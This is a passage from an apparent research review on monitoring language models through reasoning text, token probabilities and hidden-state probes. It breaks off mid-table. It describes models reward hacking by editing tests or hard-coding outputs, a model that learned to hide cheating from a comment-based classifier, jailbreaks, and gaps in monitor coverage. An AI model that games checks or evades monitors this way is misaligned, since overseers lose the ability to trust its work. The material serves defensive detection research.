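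Later publications reached similar conclusions. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) linked better base models and some architectural changes to stronger performance without written reasoning. It also linked reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data to greater control over the reasoning. Both are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but OpenAI concluded that more capable models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in its own pre-deployment tests. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative.

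### What token probabilities measure

At step t, the model gives each token v in its vocabulary a probability p_t(v), and the software samples one token, w_t. The log-probability of that token is

ℓ_t = log p_t(w_t)

It is close to zero for an expected token and far below zero for a surprising one. Entropy measures how uncertain the model was before the choice:

H_t = −Σ p_t(v) · log p_t(v), summed over the whole vocabulary

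Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if every token is equally likely. Researchers often use it as a baseline in tests of early warning.

Adding a token's log-probability to the entropy of the model's prediction measures whether the token was more surprising than the model's uncertainty would predict. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) show in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* that this sum can't detect bad reasoning, because it averages zero when tokens are sampled from the model's own probabilities, whether the reasoning is good or bad. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, so the entropy is 0.325. If the software samples the likely token, the log-probability is −0.105 and the sum is 0.22. If it samples the unlikely one, the log-probability is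 −2.303 and the sum is −1.98. The average is 0.9 × 0.22 − 0.1 × 1.98, which is zero.

The average is zero for any set of probabilities because entropy is the expected value of −ℓ_t. The sum therefore tests whether the software samples tokens according to the model's probabilities. If the software always chose the likeliest token instead, the sum would never be negative and its average would rise above zero. But when sampling is correct, the average is zero whether the model reasons soundly or writes nonsense.

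In a repetition loop, the model is almost certain of each repeated token, so log-probability, entropy and their sum are all close to zero. Entropy alone is also ambiguous, because it can be low whether the model is making progress or looping.

### A cumulative-sum alarm

Ettifouri and colleagues instead score overlapping windows of 64 tokens. The score combines average entropy, average log-probability, repeated phrases, rising confidence on repeated phrases, and sudden rises and falls in entropy. They compare each window's score with those of reference windows at a similar position in other responses. The result, q, is roughly the share of reference windows that scored at least as high.

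A single unusual window is weak evidence, so the monitor accumulates evidence over time in a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S_j = max(0, S_(j−1)) + g(q_j)

The function g is positive for unusual windows and negative for ordinary ones. With the paper's settings, a window at q = 0.5 contributes −0.58 and one at q = 0.01 contributes 1.69. The alarm goes off when S_j reaches a threshold, set to 11.43 in the main experiment. If S_j starts at zero, seven windows in a row at q = 0.01 would trigger it. These windows cover 256 tokens, since a new one starts every 32 tokens.

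The maximum in the formula prevents a good start from hiding a later failure. Without it, 50 ordinary windows would bring the total down to −29, and the monitor would then need about 24 very unusual windows to reach the threshold. Standard theory for such alarms gives guarantees about false positives, but Ettifouri and colleagues don't claim those guarantees because neighbouring windows depend on each other. They set the threshold by experiment, and 3 of 62 healthy responses triggered an alarm.

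When the alarm goes off, the system deletes the latest part of the response and regenerates it with settings that discourage repetition. Ettifouri and colleagues tested this on a compressed 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, running each problem three times.

| Test | No monitor | CUSUM monitor | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.73% | 56.40% | +1.67 points (0.47 to 2.80) |
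| Omni-MATH | 16.67% | 16.60% | −0.07 points (−0.33 to 0.20) |

On MATH-500, the system corrected 53 wrong answers and made 28 correct answers wrong, using 5% more tokens. Rewriting at random points gave no improvement, but the random version intervened less than half as often. The system intervened in 22.6% of responses on MATH-500 but only 4.6% on the harder Omni-MATH problems. Ettifouri and colleagues suggest that errors on Omni-MATH come more from a lack of ability than from loops or drift.

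The token probabilities may have contributed little even on MATH-500. In the first of the three runs, a version that monitored only repetition solved 280 of the 500 problems, compared with 281 for the full monitor and 276 with no monitor. The experiments also measure final accuracy, which depends on both detecting failing responses and repairing them, so the results don't show what share of those responses the alarm catches.

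### Entropy across positions and layers

A monitor with access to hidden states can calculate next-token entropy before the top layer. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Intermediate Layers Know* using the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer to get a rough next-token distribution at that depth. They calculated the entropy of this distribution for each prompt token at eight layers in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

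A prompt's average entropy was a weak sign of whether it was harmful, but the trend in entropy from the first token to the last was more informative. The trend was measured with Kendall's τ, which subtracts the number of token pairs where entropy falls from the number where it rises, then divides by the total number of pairs. For entropies of 3.0, 2.5, 2.6 and 1.9, one pair rises and five fall, so τ = (1 − 5) / 6, or −0.67.

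Entropy tended to fall over harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen but rise in Gemma, so an operator would need labelled examples to find which direction indicates harm in each model. Benign prompts were harder to distinguish from harmful ones when the two were written in a similar style, which suggests the trend partly reflects style. The method covers only the prompt, and Nikolenko and colleagues present it as a diagnostic, not a finished detector.

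The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weaker at the last one. Any token probabilities a provider shares come from the last layer, so a customer couldn't recover most of this signal from them.

### Combining signals to find false statements

In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Itkin (2026) describes a detector for words in a response that the source document contradicts or doesn't support. The detector combines 33 numbers for each word. Twenty describe the text, such as whether the word appears in the source. Seven come from a model that checks whether the source supports the sentence, and six come from TinyLlama, a small language model that measures how surprising the word is. Using TinyLlama means the detector doesn't need probabilities from the model that wrote the response.

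A recurrent network that read the whole sequence reached an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.730 for a logistic regression that scored each word separately. Reading the words in sequence helps because unsupported words come in runs. In the RAGTruth dataset, a word has a 90% chance of being unsupported if the previous word was, and a 0.6% chance otherwise. In earlier work that Itkin cites, entropy was close to useless after the first token of such a run, so a detector that carries evidence forward has an advantage.

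The additional signals mattered much less than the order. In a single run, the recurrent network reached 0.832 with the text features alone and 0.845 with all three kinds of features. The network also reads backwards from the end of the response, so it works as an output classifier and can't raise an alarm during generation.

### What an outside customer can obtain

Access depends on the provider, and some of these methods need more than others.

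| Signal | What the customer needs |
|---|---|
| Surprise under an observer model, as in Itkin's detector | The text of the response |
| Chain of thought | A provider that returns the reasoning |
| Log-probability of each chosen token | A provider that returns it |
| Exact entropy | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
| The full system of Ettifouri and colleagues | Those probabilities, plus control over generation so that it can go back and rewrite |
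| Entropy at middle layers | Hidden states, and so in practice the model's weights |

If a provider returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, the customer can only estimate entropy. Some providers replace the chain of thought with a summary, and even that may be missing. In AISI's tests of Astra, the interface that customers use left out up to 80% of the summaries in long simulated cyberattacks. Outside evaluators can face the same limits. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, could read Astra's reasoning but not Sol's, so it used the older GPT-5.5 in place of Sol when comparing how often the models wrote about being tested.

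## Does process monitoring catch what the other methods miss?

Two monitors complement each other when each catches failures that the other misses. Separate accuracy figures can't show this, because two monitors with equal recall may miss the same failures or different ones. Testing for it requires running both on the same responses at a fixed false-positive rate and counting the failures that only one catches.

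*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) reports a recall of 0.913 for a probe that follows hidden states during generation and 0.948 for a streaming text monitor, so the probe missed 8.7% of harmful responses and the text monitor missed 5.2%. If the misses are independent, adding the probe to the text monitor reduces the share of harmful responses missed from 5.2% to 0.45% (0.087 × 0.052). If the probe also misses everything that the text monitor misses, the share stays at 5.2%. The next table shows this calculation for 346 harmful responses.

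| Outcome | Independent misses | Fully overlapping misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors catch the response | 300 | 316 |
| Only the text monitor catches it | 28 | 12 |
| Only the probe catches it | 16 | 0 |
| Neither catches it | 2 | 18 |

The same two recalls fit either column, so the recalls alone can't tell an operator whether to run both monitors.

Using both monitors also combines their false alarms. The probe flagged 1.7% of safe responses and the text monitor flagged 5.8%, so an operator who stops a response when either one flags it would stop between 5.8% and 7.5% of safe responses. The text monitor alone might catch as many failures if the operator lowered its threshold until it flagged 7.5% of safe responses. A fair test must compare the pair with the best single monitor at the same false-positive rate.

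Doda's experiment on disguised prompts is fairly close to a proper test against an endpoint probe. Following the hidden states recovered most of the missed jailbreaks, with fewer false alarms. But the experiment followed them only to the end of the prompt, and the evidence on responses is harder to interpret.

### Reward hacking in fine-tuned models

Reward hacking is the most natural case for the argument that internal signals reveal what the output hides. Wilhelm and colleagues tested the argument on three models: Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each one with adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. For each model, they trained a "hack" adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that game a stated measure on otherwise harmless tasks, and a "control" adapter on ordinary instruction-following examples. They trained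 four more adapters on mixtures in which 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the examples were reward hacks.

The monitor reads the last four layers of the model and works in four steps:

1. At each layer, a sparse autoencoder turns the hidden state into about 8,000 features. This is a small network that learns to rebuild the hidden state from only a few active features at a time, so that each feature ideally stands for one recognisable concept.
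2. Principal component analysis compresses the features to the combinations that vary most.
3. A logistic regression gives each token a probability of reward hacking.
4. The monitor averages these probabilities over the tokens and then over the four layers. It flags the response if the result is at least 0.5.

When the model reasons before answering, the average covers only the reasoning. Otherwise it covers the whole answer.

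Wilhelm and colleagues trained the monitor only on hidden states from the control and hack adapters, so the four mixtures were models it had not been trained on. The table gives the monitor's F1 scores on direct answers, with GPT-4o's verdicts as the ground truth.

| Reward hacks in the training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
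| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The monitor's average score also rose with the share of reward hacks in the training data, though it levelled off in Qwen. Some F1 values repeat exactly, such as Falcon's 0.868 at both 10% and 90%, which would be surprising if the test sets were large.

When the models reasoned before answering, the timing of the signal differed by model family. It was high early in the reasoning and then declined in Llama, but rose towards the end in Qwen. In Falcon, it rose late when reward hacks made up 5% or 10% of the training data and was more even at higher percentages. These patterns were similar whether the reasoning was about 64 or 512 tokens long.

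Asking for reasoning instead of direct answers also raised the average score of some lightly contaminated models, mainly Llama and Falcon, but not of the control models. Wilhelm and colleagues treat this as a correlation and don't claim that reasoning causes reward hacking.

These time courses suggest that no single probe position would suit all three model families. Llama's signal has faded by the end of the reasoning, while Qwen's is still weak early on. But the experiment did not include an endpoint probe, and a faded signal may still be strong enough to detect.

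### What the F1 scores can't show

GPT-4o supplied the ground truth, so the F1 scores measure how well the monitor agrees with an output judge, not whether it catches reward hacking that the judge misses. The judge received an explicit description of reward hacking, including tricks such as stuffing an answer with keywords, and labeled each answer by whether it matched. An operator could run the same judge directly, so even a monitor with perfect scores would only be cheaper or faster.

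The training labels cause a separate problem. They mark every token from the hack adapter as reward hacking and every token from the control adapter as benign, regardless of content. An adapter changes the model's computation throughout the response, so the classifier may have learned to recognise which adapter was running.

Suppose a monitor did nothing else and flagged every answer from the hack adapter. If GPT-4o calls a share p of those answers hacks, the monitor's precision is p and its recall is 1, which gives

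F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

To match Falcon's 0.903, p would have to be 82%, and to match Qwen's 0.784, 64%. Both values are believable for models trained entirely on reward hacks, so a monitor that recognises only the adapter could have produced these scores. The results from the mixed adapters don't rule this out, because training on more reward hacks could make a model both cheat more often and resemble the hack adapter more closely. The perfect scores for the control adapters presumably mean that neither GPT-4o nor the monitor found any hacks there.

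The experiment also provides limited evidence about monitoring during generation, because the monitor averages over the whole span before deciding. It computes token scores along the way, but the F1 scores measure only the decisions about complete spans.

### Honest and cheating code from the same model

Unless the honest and dishonest responses in an experiment come from the same model, a probe may only be recognising the model. For *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems. The model had up to three turns to write code and received the test results after each failed turn. It was told to make a test script print "ALL PASS" by any means necessary. In one version of the task, the model could edit the tests as well as its solution. In the other, the tests were read-only, so the model could cheat only by writing code that recognised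 the test inputs or printed the expected outputs.

GPT-5.4 labelled most of the attempts, using the final files, the changes to the tests and the results of running the code. A simple rule labelled the rest as honest because they had failed the tests without changing them. A human annotator who couldn't see the labels gave the same label to 97.0% of 305 sampled attempts. The test set has 40,552 attempts at 315 problems that the monitors had not seen in training, and 7,944 of the attempts contain a shortcut.

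Jiang and colleagues compared three kinds of evidence:

- Hidden states saved while the model wrote its last turn. The main scorer, a version of MultiMax, gives each token a score and averages the eight highest.
- Hidden states recomputed afterwards, by running the finished files through the model once more.
- Static features of the finished files, 22 numbers that describe changes to the tests and how often the expected outputs appear literally in the solution, among other things.

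The recomputed states need nothing from the original run except its text, so this monitor counts as an output classifier.

A combined monitor adds up four scores, one from the static features and three from different scorers of the saved states. It first rescales each score by its average and spread in the training data:

combined score = z_fixed + z_MultiMax + z_rolling + z_static

A score with z = 2 is two standard deviations above average. An attempt with z = 2 on all three hidden-state scores and z = 0 on the static features has a combined score of 6.

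The next table gives recall at a 1% false-positive rate, which can show whether two monitors complement each other. Jiang and colleagues set each threshold on half of the test problems and measured recall on the other half, then swapped the halves.

| Evidence | All attempts | Attempts with editable tests |
|---|---|---|
| Static features | 74.6% | 93.4% |
| Saved hidden states, MultiMax | 92.0% | 70.9% |
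| Recomputed hidden states | 97.6% | 96.5% |
| Saved hidden states plus static features | 99.3% | 98.2% |

Saved hidden states help catch shortcuts that the static features miss. Where the tests were editable, the static features missed 6.6% of shortcuts and MultiMax, a hidden-state score, missed 29.1%. If these misses were independent, 1.9% of shortcuts would escape both. The combined monitor missed 1.8% at the same false-positive rate, so the two kinds of evidence must miss largely different shortcuts. This comparison is only approximate because the combined monitor also includes two other hidden-state scores.

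It's less clear that saved states add anything to a good method that uses only the finished code. The 22 static features are a crude summary of a program. The recomputed states, which use only text, caught 97.6% of all shortcuts on their own. On the paper's main accuracy measure, an AUROC that compares attempts at the same problem, the combined monitor and the recomputed states scored nearly the same, at 0.997 and 0.998. A better comparison would add the static features to the recomputed states as well. If that pair also reached 99.3%, the extra catches would come from combining hidden states with static features, and saving the states during generation would only improve speed.

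The combined monitor added about 8 milliseconds per attempt, compared with 32 for recomputing the states. A simpler text judge was much less accurate. When Jiang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether each submission took a shortcut, its answers caught 68.4% of shortcuts at a 1% false-positive rate. It flagged nearly all the hard-coded answers but missed most of the tampering with tests.

### When the text is already enough

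The benefit of adding hidden states disappeared in a second model. Jiang and colleagues repeated the version with editable tests on Llama 3.1 8B, where 2,506 of the 2,529 shortcuts in the test set involved tampering with the tests. The static features alone reached an AUROC of 0.995. Adding hidden states lowered it to 0.987, probably because the combined score gives its weaker parts the same weight as the strongest. Checking only whether the test file had changed scored 0.942, slightly above the best hidden-state scorer at 0.939.

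Text alone can also be enough to detect hard-coded answers. When the tests were read-only, seven features of the solution file separated cheating from honest code with an AUROC of 0.983 among attempts that passed the visible tests. Scorers that used the saved hidden states did slightly better, with AUROCs between 0.993 and 0.998.

One result seems at first to show that hidden states can be used to detect cheating that is not detectable from text. Jiang and colleagues further trained Qwen3-8B on coding problems and penalized it whenever a word-frequency classifier flagged likely cheating. The model kept cheating but mostly stopped writing comments that named the shortcut. Late in training, the classifier gave 339 of 344 shortcuts a score below 0.5, while a hidden-state scorer that was not used in training flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

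But the seven-feature detector, which looks for expected outputs copied into the code, also flagged 89% of the 339 shortcuts that the word-frequency classifier had missed. It wrongly flagged 17% of honest solutions. Most of the evidence was in the code, whereas the word-frequency classifier had depended on comments. How much the hidden states appeared to add therefore depended largely on which text-based detector they were compared with.

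This experiment can't measure detection of cheating that leaves no trace in the finished files, because the labels describe those files. Its instructions also encouraged cheating. With a neutral prompt and read-only tests, only 37 of 4,000 attempts involved a shortcut. At a threshold set for 1% false positives on the main test set, MultiMax caught 73% of those and flagged 0.1% of the honest attempts. The low false-positive rate is reassuring, but 37 cases are too few to estimate recall well.

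### Following every token compared with reading the last one

*HACKTRACE* supports following every token more clearly than it supports reading hidden states instead of text. It compares two scorers that read the same layers of the same model and were trained on the same attempts. The scorer that used only the last token reached an AUROC of 0.971, while MultiMax, which followed every token, reached 0.987. Their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

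The gap was far larger for an unfamiliar kind of cheating. Jiang and colleagues trained scorers only on attempts where the model could edit the tests, and nearly all the cheating in those attempts was test tampering. They then evaluated the scorers on attempts where the model could cheat only in its solution.

| How the scorer uses the tokens | Editable tests only in training | Both kinds in training |
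|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.592 | 0.995 |
| Attention pooling | 0.671 | 0.997 |
| Highest rolling mean | 0.770 | 0.997 |
| Mean | 0.785 | 0.997 |
| MultiMax | 0.959 | 0.997 |

The last-token scorer did little better than chance on cheating it had not trained on. Monitors that used all the tokens did better, but by very different amounts, so how a monitor combines the tokens also matters. The differences almost vanished once the training data included both kinds of cheating. But an operator can't collect examples of every failure in advance, so the column for unfamiliar cheating is the better guide.

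The definition of failure had an even larger effect. Jiang and colleagues trained some monitors to detect only successful cheating, where the code passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. If the model deleted one failing test but another still failed, the attempt counted as a negative example. Where the tests were editable, monitors reading recomputed hidden states detected attempts to cheat with an AUROC of 0.998 when trained on all such attempts, but only 0.133 when trained on successful ones. The monitors trained on successful cheating had learned to rate failed cheating as less suspicious than honest work. Two monitors may therefore disagree about a case because they were trained on different definitions of failure, rather than because they had access to different evidence.

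### Text monitors and probes on harmful responses

Guan and colleagues compared text monitors and probes on the same harmful and safe responses. They used two jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one based on role play and one designed to suppress refusals. The test set for complete responses has 346 harmful and 483 safe examples.

All four probes read layer 48 and differ only in how they combine the tokens: the mean, the last token, the highest rolling mean over 16 tokens, or attention pooling. The two text monitors are Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the same 20,000 labelled responses as the probes, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, used without further training.

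| Monitor | AUROC on finished responses | Recall while streaming | Safe responses flagged while streaming | Median position of the first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 90.8% | 8.1% | 29.1% |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 61.8% | 14.5% | 25.7% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 91.3% | 1.7% | 14.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 82.4% | 4.7% | 15.4% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 57.5% | 16.3% | 15.8% |
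| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.996 | 94.8% | 5.8% | 3.4% |

The last column gives the position as a share of the response's length and covers only the harmful responses that the monitor detected. It doesn't show whether an alarm came before the harm.

On finished responses, the text monitors were better. The difference in AUROC was small (0.996 versus 0.982), but the difference in false alarms was larger. At the thresholds meant to allow 1% false positives, the fine-tuned text monitor and the rolling probe both caught 92.8% of harmful responses, but the text monitor flagged 0.2% of safe responses and the probe flagged 6.8%. At the thresholds meant to allow 5%, Qwen3Guard-Stream and the attention probe both caught 96.8% of harmful responses, but Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 5.6% of safe responses and the probe flagged 14.5%.

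The fine-tuned monitor learned from the same examples as the probes, so its lead doesn't come from more training data. But the monitor used billions of parameters to process the text, while each probe was a small classifier on one layer. The result therefore compares two practical monitors and doesn't measure how much information the text and the hidden states contain.

The study's judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, also reads text, which could favour the text monitors. But it is fairly reliable. An author labelled 624 jailbreak responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the judge agreed on 98.6%.

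During streaming, Qwen3Guard-Stream had the highest recall and raised the earliest alarms, while the rolling probe raised the fewest false alarms. Their false-positive rates differ by more than a factor of three, so these results don't show which is better. At equal false-positive rates, the rolling probe might have the higher recall.

The small calibration set makes it hard to equalize false-alarm rates. Guan and colleagues chose thresholds for finished responses using only 51 safe responses, so each false alarm adds about 2 percentage points to the measured rate. Thresholds intended to give a 5% rate produced rates from 5.6% to 19.0% on the test set.

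### Does the gain come from timing or from hidden states?

These experiments make it possible to change one part of the monitor at a time, and they show that a probe can work well on finished responses but poorly during streaming. The last-token and rolling probes both read hidden states, and they did equally well on finished responses. During streaming, the rolling probe caught 91.3% of harmful responses, while the last-token probe caught 61.8% and raised over eight times as many false alarms.

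The two text monitors show the same pattern. They performed almost equally well on finished responses, but recall during streaming was 57.5% for the fine-tuned model and 94.8% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The main reason is probably that the fine-tuned model was trained on complete responses, while Qwen3Guard-Stream was trained to label each token, though their other training data also differed. Whether a monitor reads text or hidden states, its scores have to be meaningful on unfinished responses.

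There is much less reason to expect extra catches from monitoring hidden states instead of text when the timing is the same. On finished responses, the text monitors did better. During streaming, the best text monitor caught slightly more than the best probe, though with more false alarms. In this study, a good streaming text monitor provided most of the benefit of following the process. The text monitor and the rolling probe may still have missed different responses, in which case using both would catch more, but the overall scores can't show whether they did.

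In the coding experiment, saved hidden states had a small advantage on unfinished work. Jiang and colleagues compared MultiMax with a "self-report" probe, which adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes" to the conversation, runs the model on them, and reads the resulting hidden state. The table shows AUROCs for attempts at the same problem as more of the last turn became available.

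| Share of the last turn available | MultiMax on saved states | Self-report probe |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.833 | 0.798 |
| 50% | 0.917 | 0.899 |
| 75% | 0.949 | 0.902 |
| 90% | 0.982 | 0.948 |
| 100% | 0.987 | 0.990 |

MultiMax led the self-report probe before the turn ended, especially at 75%, and fell slightly behind on the complete turn. The exception was at 25% where the tests were editable, when the self-report probe led. Both monitors were trained on complete turns, so the results on partial turns may partly reflect which one handles fragments better. The self-report probe also reads hidden states, and Jiang and colleagues did not include a text monitor designed for streaming, so this comparison can't separate information in the saved states from information in the text.

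Monitoring hidden states has a clearer advantage in computation. Guan and colleagues estimate that Qwen3Guard-Stream needs about 760,000 times as much additional computation as the rolling probe, provided the probe can reuse hidden states the model has already computed. An operator without enough compute to run a text monitor on every response may still be able to run a probe. The probe would then catch failures that would otherwise be missed, including some the text monitor could have caught.

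A probe can also match a stand-alone guard on finished responses. The Sing Team's probe averaged an F1 of 87.3 over eight response benchmarks, compared with 86.0 for Qwen3Guard-Gen in strict mode. That suggests the deficit in the study by Guan and colleagues comes partly from their particular probes or training data, and isn't a general limit of hidden states. But the 1.3-point lead is small compared with the differences that labelling alone can cause, and average F1 doesn't measure whether the two miss the same responses.

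### Blocking responses that the probe flags

A monitor can also catch what the model's own safety training fails to prevent. Guan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct after using direct preference optimisation to train it to prefer safe responses over unsafe ones. The two jailbreaks then succeeded 5.8% of the time on average. Further fine-tuning on 20,000 harmless instruction-following examples raised the success rate to 50.0%.

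They then used the rolling probe to replace flagged responses with refusals, or to have the model rewrite them safely.

| Model after the harmless fine-tuning | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 50.0% | 10.8% |
| Flagged responses blocked | 4.2% | 12.4% |
| Flagged responses rewritten | 4.2% | 12.0% |

Blocking stopped about 92% of the otherwise successful attacks and raised the rate of unnecessary refusals by 1.6 percentage points. It also cut successful attacks from 63.9% to 5.6% on a model with a different safeguard, which shifts hidden states away from unsafe responses during generation. Strengthening that shift after an alarm was less reliable than blocking, and at some thresholds it made attacks succeed more often. How well rewriting worked depended more on the model than it did for blocking, and rewriting worked well on this larger model.

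However, Guan and colleagues ran the 14-billion-parameter model's completed responses through Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and used the probe to score that second model's hidden states, rather than following the first model as it wrote. The monitor therefore acted as an output classifier, much like the observer in *Grounding Probes*. It also no longer saved computation, since processing a response with a 32-billion-parameter model takes far more than running a 4-billion-parameter guard.

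The results show that an external check can make up for lost safety training, at least against attackers who don't adapt to it. Text monitors also reduced successful attacks when Guan and colleagues used them to trigger the blocking, so the protection didn't depend on reading hidden states.

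## Do alarms come before the failure?

An alarm a quarter of the way through a response is late if the harm began in the first sentence. The pesticide answer, for example, turns dangerous at token 180 of 300. Evaluating the finished answer is response classification. Raising an alarm at token 180 or later is failure detection, because the failure has already begun. Only an alarm before token 180 is an early warning, because the answer does not yet contain anything dangerous.

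### What the usual measures leave out

AUROC doesn't distinguish between these tasks because researchers usually compute it from the highest token score in each response, regardless of whether it occurs at token 100, 178 or 290.

De Negri and colleagues rearranged the scores of three probes for repetition loops and showed that the same AUROC is compatible with almost any alarm timing. In one version, they shuffled the token scores within each response, and in another, they kept only the highest score and set the rest to the minimum. Both versions have the same AUROC as the original probe because the highest score is still there. But with a threshold that allowed alarms on 1% of healthy responses, the first alarm came before the loop in about 95% of cases after shuffling, and in 1% to 2% of cases when only the highest score remained. Neither version is a usable monitor, because both need the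 finished response.

The share of the response read before an alarm also doesn't show whether the alarm came before the failure. The Streaming Content Monitor reads 18% of a response on average before an alarm, which would be token 54 of a 300-token answer. That is early for the pesticide answer but late for one that is harmful from its first word.

The same problem occurs in medicine. De Negri and colleagues cite an evaluation of a hospital's sepsis prediction system, which had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions. The AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, for those made before clinicians had ordered any relevant test or treatment. Much of the system's apparent predictive ability may have come from the doctors' own suspicions.

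### Scoring alarms against the onset

In November 2026, De Negri and colleagues proposed PREWARN ("pre-onset warning evaluation"), a protocol for any failure that begins at an identifiable token. It requires the monitor's score at every token and a label for the onset of each failure. The evaluator first sets the alarm threshold on validation data. For loops, the evaluator does this by limiting the share of healthy responses that may raise an alarm. If missed failures matter more than false alarms, the limit can apply to misses instead. The evaluator then applies the threshold unchanged to the test responses and compares the first alarm in each failing response with the onset of the failure.

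Suppose four responses fall into loops:

| Onset | First alarm | Alarm minus onset |
|---|---|---|
| Token 500 | Token 350 | −150 |
| Token 900 | Token 880 | −20 |
| Token 1,200 | Token 1,260 | +60 |
| Token 2,000 | None | – |

The detection rate is 3 of 4, since any alarm counts. The early-warning rate is 2 of 3, because it covers only the failures that had an alarm. The lead is the median of the last column, which is 20 tokens before the onset. Warning coverage is the share of the 256 tokens just before the onset that were flagged.

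Each of these measures can mislead if read alone. A monitor that flags tokens everywhere gets high warning coverage without detecting any sign of a coming loop, so PREWARN also records how much the monitor flags further before the onset. Random alarms sometimes come before the onset too, especially when it is late, so the protocol calculates their early-warning rate for comparison.

### Repetition loops in three models

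De Negri and colleagues applied PREWARN to Apertus-8B-Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B. Each model gave ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts on maths, code, instruction following and medicine, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. A loop counted as a failure only if it lasted until that limit. Claude Sonnet 5 read the responses that hit the limit and quoted the text where each loop began. Human reviewers then checked the loops in the test sets. They confirmed at least 97% of the loops for each model, and kept Claude's starting point for 74% to 92% of the confirmed loops.

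The main monitor was a linear probe at one layer, trained to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the onset. The table compares it with two simple rules, using thresholds meant to allow alarms on 5% of healthy responses. The length rule flags only the last token of a response that reaches 4,096 tokens. The repetition rule measures how many recent tokens had already appeared shortly before.

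| Model | Monitor | AUROC | Early-warning rate | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Length rule | 0.999 | 0% | 3,276 tokens after onset |
| | Repetition rule | 0.998 | 26.7% | 230 after |
| | Probe | 0.999 | 65.8% | 172 before |
| Llama | Length rule | 0.999 | 0% | 2,958 after |
| | Repetition rule | 0.998 | 35.9% | 262 after |
| | Probe | 0.999 | 59.4% | 137 before |
| Mistral | Length rule | 1.000 | 0% | 3,688 after |
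| | Repetition rule | 0.997 | 20.0% | 301 after |
| | Probe | 0.992 | 26.2% | 108 after |

The length rule has a nearly perfect AUROC but can never give advance warning, because it raises its alarm only when the loop has used up the whole length limit. The repetition rule's alarms come before the onset only slightly more often than random alarms, which do so 24.6%, 34.0% and 16.7% of the time. The probe's first alarm usually comes before the loop on Apertus and Llama, but after it on Mistral.

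A probe with small trainable adapters in the layers below it extended the median lead to 232 tokens on Apertus and 182 on Llama, but was still 44 tokens late on Mistral. Because the adapters change the hidden states, this probe needs a second pass through those layers. At the same layer on Apertus, adapters raised warning coverage from 18.6% to 52.3% but the early-warning rate only from 65.8% to 69.5%. Many of the extra flags were in responses that already had an early alarm, often long before the loop.

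An operator who picks a probe by AUROC may get one that is poor at early warning. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 ways of training a probe on Apertus and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical rankings. The ranking by warning coverage on test data agreed only weakly with the ranking by AUROC on validation data (τ = 0.33), but closely with the ranking by warning coverage on validation data (τ = 0.94).

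The probe's lead shrinks quickly when fewer false alarms are allowed. With false alarms limited to 1%, its early-warning rate fell to 42.8% on Apertus, 18.4% on Llama and 7.9% on Mistral, and the median first alarm came after the onset in all three. The rate also fell on competitive programming and medical questions, which were absent from training, to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral at the 5% limit. The probe flagged under 1% of healthy responses to these questions, so the threshold was stricter than intended. A lower one might recover some warnings, but an operator wouldn't know in advance that the threshold was too strict.

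The probes may also be partly detecting length. On Apertus and Llama, loops typically start after a healthy response would have ended, and the probes flag healthy responses more as they get longer. A probe that partly detects overlong responses would still give useful warnings of loops, but it would be little use for failures that start early.

### Why loops may be a special case

Loops suit this kind of test unusually well because they have a fairly clear beginning, often after hundreds of ordinary tokens, and nobody is trying to hide them. De Negri and colleagues leave harmful content and false claims to future work, and note that other failures may need different training or something other than a linear probe.

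Harmful responses often become harmful so early that there is little or no time for a warning. In the responses used to test when Qwen3Guard-Stream raises an alarm, the harm was nearly always in the first sentence. In such cases, an alarm before the harm would have to be based on the prompt or the first few words, so an endpoint probe at the last prompt token might work as well as monitoring during generation.

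Deception may have no onset. A model can mislead by choosing which true statements to include, and no single token marks where that begins. Even to mark where an outright lie begins, an annotator needs to know what the model had represented as true, which the text doesn't show. If the model was set on deceiving before it began to answer, detecting this at any point matters more than lead time. A deceptive model or a determined attacker might also evade the monitor, which an accidental loop can't do.

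### Harm that starts late

To test timing on harmful content, a benchmark needs responses that start safely. *SingProbe Technical Report* introduces one, SingStreamBench, with six tiers:

| Tier | Question | Response | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | Original | Ordinary performance |
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe refusal | False alarms caused by the question |
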